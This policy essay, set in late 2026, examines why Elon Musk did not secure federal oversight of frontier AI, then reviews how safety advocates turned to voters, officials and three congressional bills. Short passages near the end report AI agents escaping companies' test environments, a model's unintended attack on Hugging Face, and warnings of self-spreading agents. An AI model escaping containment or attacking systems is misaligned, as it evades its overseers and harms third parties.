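While running DOGE, Musk attacked OpenAI's Stargate project within hours of its announcement, and he reportedly tried to block OpenAI's data center deal in Abu Dhabi. After he left at the end of May 2025, he seems to have said nothing prominent about the ten-year bar on state AI laws, the AI Action Plan, SB 53 or Trump's December order. He could have endorsed SB 53 with a single post on X, as he had done for SB 1047 in August 2024, during the presidential campaign.

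A shortage of time can explain why Musk never drafted a policy or took over part of David Sacks's job. But it can explain why he didn't post even a sentence about oversight only if he also cared less about oversight than about many other things he posted on.

### Less influence than advocates supposed

Transformer thought this unlikely in January 2025, but later events make it more plausible. Stargate and the Abu Dhabi deal went ahead. Musk fell out with Trump within months and later complained that he could change little even in federal spending. Trump also had firm views on AI. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted that his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

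If Musk had wanted oversight but had little influence, he would have tried and failed. He publicly opposed the 2025 tax bill and lost, posting dozens of times in one night, but no similar fight over frontier AI oversight is publicly known. He might have expected to lose and saved his goodwill with Trump for other causes. That would explain his silence on federal policy, but not on SB 53, a California bill he could have supported without Trump's help.

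Musk's influence also seems to have depended on what he asked for. Trump was already inclined to cut the government and to reject an AI regulator, so Musk's success with DOGE and his reported success against the regulator are poor evidence that he could change the president's mind. Advocates needed him to do that, but in 2024 they judged his influence mainly by his access to Trump.

### xAI's commercial interest

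If Musk was mainly protecting his company, he would likely have opposed rules that burdened xAI and deals that favored its rivals, while accepting requirements that burdened it little. Most of what he and the company did from 2025 onward fits this pattern. He fought OpenAI's two big data center projects. xAI praised the Action Plan for removing regulatory barriers, released Grok 4 without a safety report and sued two states. Musk reportedly objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate the regulator.

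His endorsement of SB 1047 is harder to explain this way, because xAI was already training large models and the bill would have applied to it. His apparent silence on the ten-year bar is also harder to explain this way. xAI stood to gain from the bar and later complained in court about a "patchwork" of state rules, yet Musk does not seem to have defended the bar while he was attacking the rest of the bill that contained it.

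Commercial interest did not necessarily make an AI company oppose federal rules either. By June 2026, some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarized in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). A company might well prefer a strict but predictable rule to a sudden order that takes its best model offline. But those controls had affected Anthropic and OpenAI, so Musk's company had less reason to want more predictable rules.

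One weakness of this explanation is that, after the fact, one could find a commercial motive for almost anything Musk did. Even his support for a slowdown would help a company trying to catch up, if its rivals slowed down more. The explanation is more convincing about where he put his effort, because when he worked hard on AI policy, his company or its main rival usually had something at stake.

### A belief that his own lab should win

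Musk may have seen no conflict between warning about AI and building it. In his February 2026 interview, he put his hope in giving AI good values. If he believed xAI was the company most likely to do that, he would have seen its success as a contribution to safety and government inspection of its models as a distraction.

Someone who believed that human survival depends on the values xAI gives its models should have run an unusually careful lab and made checking those values its most important job. But xAI had no safety team, and Musk defended that. He may sincerely think that safety departments are for show and that an AI devoted to truth will be safe anyway. But the company's models had already behaved in ways it did not predict, and without systematic tests it had no good way to know which values it had given them.

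The belief probably helps explain why Musk kept building AI. It is a much weaker explanation for his silence on rules for other companies, since he should have welcomed such rules if he thought those companies were the dangerous ones.

### Distrust of the regulators

Musk may still have wanted oversight but objected to whoever was going to run it. This would explain why xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code and sued Colorado over its discrimination law, and why Musk suggested in July 2026 that AI companies review each other's models.

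But for most of this period the federal regulators would have been Trump's appointees, and several of them were Musk's friends or allies. Under the May 2026 draft order, the National Security Agency would have set the threshold for testing, and no rival company would have been in charge. Someone worried about "woke" officials and competitors would have had little to fear from it. Musk denied lobbying against the order and said he did not know what was in it.

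Musk's other proposals are also hard to reconcile with distrust. SB 1047 would have given enforcement powers to California's attorney general, a Democrat, and Musk supported it the same year he went to court against the state's deepfake law. His peer review idea could have led to OpenAI inspecting Grok. Distrust can explain his objections to particular rules, but he also did nothing to support versions that avoided those objections.

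Other priorities reasonably explain Musk's conduct in the first few months. After that, commercial interest and distrust of regulators fit the most events with the fewest exceptions. Both usually favored the same actions, so Musk himself may not know which mattered more. A rule that costs his company money but comes from people he trusts would help separate the two, and such a rule may come soon. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If Musk's company gives a tough auditor real access, that would be evidence that distrust of regulators influenced him more than commercial interest did.

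### Which of the four premises failed

In 2024, safety advocates' hopes for Musk depended on four premises: that his concern about AI was sincere, that he would use his influence to act on it, that Trump would listen, and that the result would be oversight of frontier AI.

Of the advocates' assumptions, the belief that Musk was sincere has held up best. He kept warning about extinction when doing so gained him nothing and fit poorly with his own business. His concern about the danger looks genuine, but advocates also needed him to be sincere about the remedy, and his support for independent oversight faded between 2024 and 2026.

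The clearest failure was that Musk used his influence on government spending, immigration and OpenAI's deals instead of AI safety. He may have raised AI oversight with Trump in private, but nothing Trump did in 2025 suggests that he did. If reports from September 2026 are right, Musk eventually used his influence against a regulator.

Musk never visibly made the case, so nobody found out whether Trump would have listened to him. Others who tried to persuade Trump had mixed results. He dismissed the companies' call for a slowdown within a day, but he signed a testing order in June after his own officials persisted. He could accept a modest request that followed a visible threat to American security, but a warning about the end of humanity seems to have moved him much less.

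Even with Trump's attention, Musk would probably have obtained weaker measures than Max Tegmark wanted. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. The administration later adopted voluntary tests for hacking and a non-binding accord. Apart from the secrecy, these were fairly close to the referee Musk had described in 2023, but they were far from binding national standards.

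### The odds of the hope

Suppose that in November 2024 an advocate was 90 percent sure that Musk was sincere and gave each of the other premises an even chance, assuming the ones before it held. These numbers are only an illustration. The chance of all four being true would be:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1125, or about 11 percent.

Complete certainty about Musk's sincerity would raise the advocate's total only to 12.5 percent, while certainty about any one of the other three premises would double it to 22.5 percent. Much of the public case for Musk in 2024 consisted of his ten years of warnings, which were good evidence of his sincerity, the premise least in doubt. Evidence about what he would ask Trump for, and how hard he would push, was much more useful but scarce.

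An appeal to Musk should also be judged by how much it raised the 11 percent chance, because he might have acted without one. If the petition by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised the chance that he would use his influence from 50 to 54 percent, the overall chance would rise from 11.25 to 12.15 percent. That is less than one percentage point, but it would still be an excellent use of a few weeks of a small group's time if success meant federal oversight of a technology that might kill everyone.

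The petition was reasonable as long as its downsides stayed small. One risk was that advocates would neglect other work, such as the bills to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, while they waited for Musk. There is little sign that they did, since ARI had organized a letter in support of the institute only the month before and other strategists were making plans that did not depend on him.

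Advocates could also have lent Musk credibility. ARI praised him for drawing attention to existential risk, and Musk, who owns an AI company, could cite that praise when people accuse him of neglecting safety. It may also be awkward to criticize someone after telling the president to appoint him. These problems would have been worse if prominent groups had kept vouching for Musk after he stayed silent during his first months in Washington, but Transformer was publicly attacking him by Inauguration Day.

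Relying on Musk was also politically risky, because he was one of the most divisive people in the country and a cause closely tied to him could have lost Democratic support. That does not appear to have happened either, since Democrats wrote or co-wrote all the main frontier AI bills of late 2026.

The arithmetic also counts failure as zero, but an insider who isn't persuaded may use the same access against the cause, as Musk reportedly did in 2026. Although advocates had few ways to prevent that, the risk was a reason not to ask Trump to give him even more power over AI policy without firm safeguards.

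### What Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent had

Two officials with no known history in AI safety had more success with Trump than Musk did. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped revive the testing order that Sacks had stopped in May, and Trump signed it twelve days after refusing to. Wiles did not usually handle AI policy day to day. But according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she was receptive when Bessent warned her what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector.

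Bessent was responsible for the financial system, so a model that could break into bank software was his problem whatever he thought about superintelligence. Musk warned about a far larger danger, but no one in the cabinet had the job of dealing with it at the time.

They also had authority and staff. According to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, Wiles took charge of the officials trying to revive the order, while Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives to find a way forward. Luke Pettit, one of Bessent's deputies, became the Treasury's main official on AI and turned Bessent's plans into work for staff. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that by September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

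In early 2025 Musk had influence with the president, but his job was to advise on federal spending, not AI. The Commerce Department held many of the most important tools for AI policy, including CAISI and the export control bureau. The White House science office had helped write Trump's AI policy, but a source quoted by Axios in September 2026 dismissed it as a shop of "thinkers" without regulatory power, and Musk's role gave him even less.

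People in the industry also trusted Bessent. One of Axios' sources said in June that companies and critical infrastructure operators saw him as "a sober actor". Musk, by contrast, was suing OpenAI and competing with every other frontier developer, so rivals would have distrusted any rule he proposed.

Finally, Wiles and Bessent asked little of AI companies. TechCentral.ie placed them in a middle camp that wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. An unnamed person told The Daily Beast that Wiles was privately "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", but most of the industry could accept the policy she promoted.

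Some of their success came from lucky timing. They could point to Mythos as evidence of danger in the spring of 2026, and Musk had nothing like it during his four months in government. He might have done better with the same evidence.

Their success was also limited. That summer the administration circulated a draft order for an industry-funded regulator, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By mid-September, Trump had reportedly dropped the idea.

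Sacks had already left his White House post when he stopped the May ceremony with a phone call. Reviving the order took days of work by officials who could get several agencies and companies to agree. Friendship with a president can be enough to block a policy, but creating one usually takes someone who holds office. Advocates wanted Musk to help create policy, and for most of the term he had only enough power to block it.

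### Whether the case counts against insider strategies

One disappointing insider does not prove that insider strategies fail. Political scientists distinguish insider lobbying, in which a group persuades officials directly, from outsider lobbying, in which it pressures them through voters, the press and campaigns. Many groups do both, since officials have more reason to meet with people who can also influence voters. Wiles and Bessent, also insiders, delivered some oversight. Musk was an unusual choice because he owned a company that nearly any rule on frontier AI would affect, and his position depended on Trump's personal goodwill.

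An insider's private successes are also easy to miss. If an insider persuades a president not to close an office, there may be no announcement or leak. Musk could have protected the AI Safety Institute in this way, though there is no evidence that he did.

Musk's case is a better argument against relying on insiders who have an AI company to protect, and Anthropic is a second example. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that for years part of the company's stated plan was that leading in AI would earn it influence in Washington, which it could use to argue for rules that matched the danger. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release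 of a dangerous model. He thought business interests were winning out over safety.

Anthropic's record is more mixed than Musk's. It supported SB 53 in California, and Amodei publicly called for an agency that could block releases. But taking part in policy discussions had not made its private proposals as strong as its public ones. An advocate considering whether to rely on an insider could ask what that person would lose under the proposed rule, and whether they have the authority and staff to write it. For Musk, the answers to both questions were public in November 2024.

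### What advocates did afterward

Tegmark, ARI and Otto Barten, whose treaty proposal had named Musk as a reason for optimism, do not appear to have published any retrospective on why Musk did not do what they had hoped. The nearest equivalents came from journalists in January 2025, when Transformer accused Musk of abdicating responsibility and Parmy Olson reconsidered her forecast that he would restrain Trump. The advocates' later campaigns are better evidence of how their thinking changed.

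In Lisbon, Tegmark had talked about helping political leaders understand the danger. By May 2026 his Future of Life Institute was focusing more on voters. In its poll of Republicans, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security, according to Kahn. Like other advocacy polls, it probably overstates how much voters would insist on such a power. The day after Trump called off the signing, Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, said that Sacks and the Silicon Valley faction had prevailed for now. He expected pressure to build because Mythos was only the first model of its kind, and within two weeks he was proved right about the testing order.

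By then, advocates also had other ways to reach Trump's supporters. Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve humans rather than replace them, organized the May letter that Steve Bannon signed. In 2024, Musk had looked like the obvious link between the AI safety movement and the right. Eighteen months later, many of the conservatives calling for powerful models to require government approval had become interested in the subject through concerns about jobs, children or religion, and some of them distrusted technology billionaires in general.

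ARI's change of approach is the easiest to see. In 2024 it wanted Musk, the owner of an AI company, to advise the president. On September 16, 2026, ARI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). Without mentioning Musk, they asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

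Trump's accord two weeks later met none of these requests in full, because its outside audits depended on a promise. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The states had done more. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws help explain why the groups wrote to the Senate about state powers, since a weak federal law that overrode them could have left the country with less oversight than it had.

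Advocates have most recently turned to elections. Hashim and colleagues introduced a series of Transformer articles on AI in the 2028 presidential race. One reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, and another predicted that campaign spending on AI would far exceed that of the 2026 midterms. Relying on campaign spending is risky for advocates because the largest AI companies can spend far more than nonprofits. But candidates elected partly by voters worried about AI would have a reason to care about the issue that Musk lacked.

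### The three bills in Congress

Congress became more promising in the fall of 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' test environments. The day after Amodei's essay, Schiff (2026), a senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that companies and workers in his state had been telling him about the existential threat for years. He wanted a law placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Two days later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. That week, Basu thought agreement on federal rules in 2026 was almost unimaginable, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December.

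The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, shows how far the debate moved. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, one supporter welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". ARI objected that the bill would override state laws at once, while the private market it created for checking companies' safety work would take years to set up. The override had no end date, and developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release a seriously dangerous model.

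Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone and lets the government block dangerous models, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. Trahan says they are still talking.

Hashim and colleagues compared the bill with two newer ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

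| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
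| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release, with emergency powers |

Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they might catch an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

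It is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight of their work. Hashim and colleagues wrote that, in practice, this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would give officials the legal power to impose the kind of slowdown that Amodei had called for.

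In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself", less than two months after Trump had praised the companies' self-policing. Her office also promised civil penalties and described the federal rules as a minimum that states could add to. Maloy stressed that last point on behalf of her state, Utah.

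The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. In September, Amodei had warned of self-spreading AI agents within six months.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, which Democrats will control. Trump could still veto anything the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the advocates who turned from Musk to Congress still need either Trump's signature or the votes of a large share of Republicans. Only one Republican had formally backed any of the three bills by early December.
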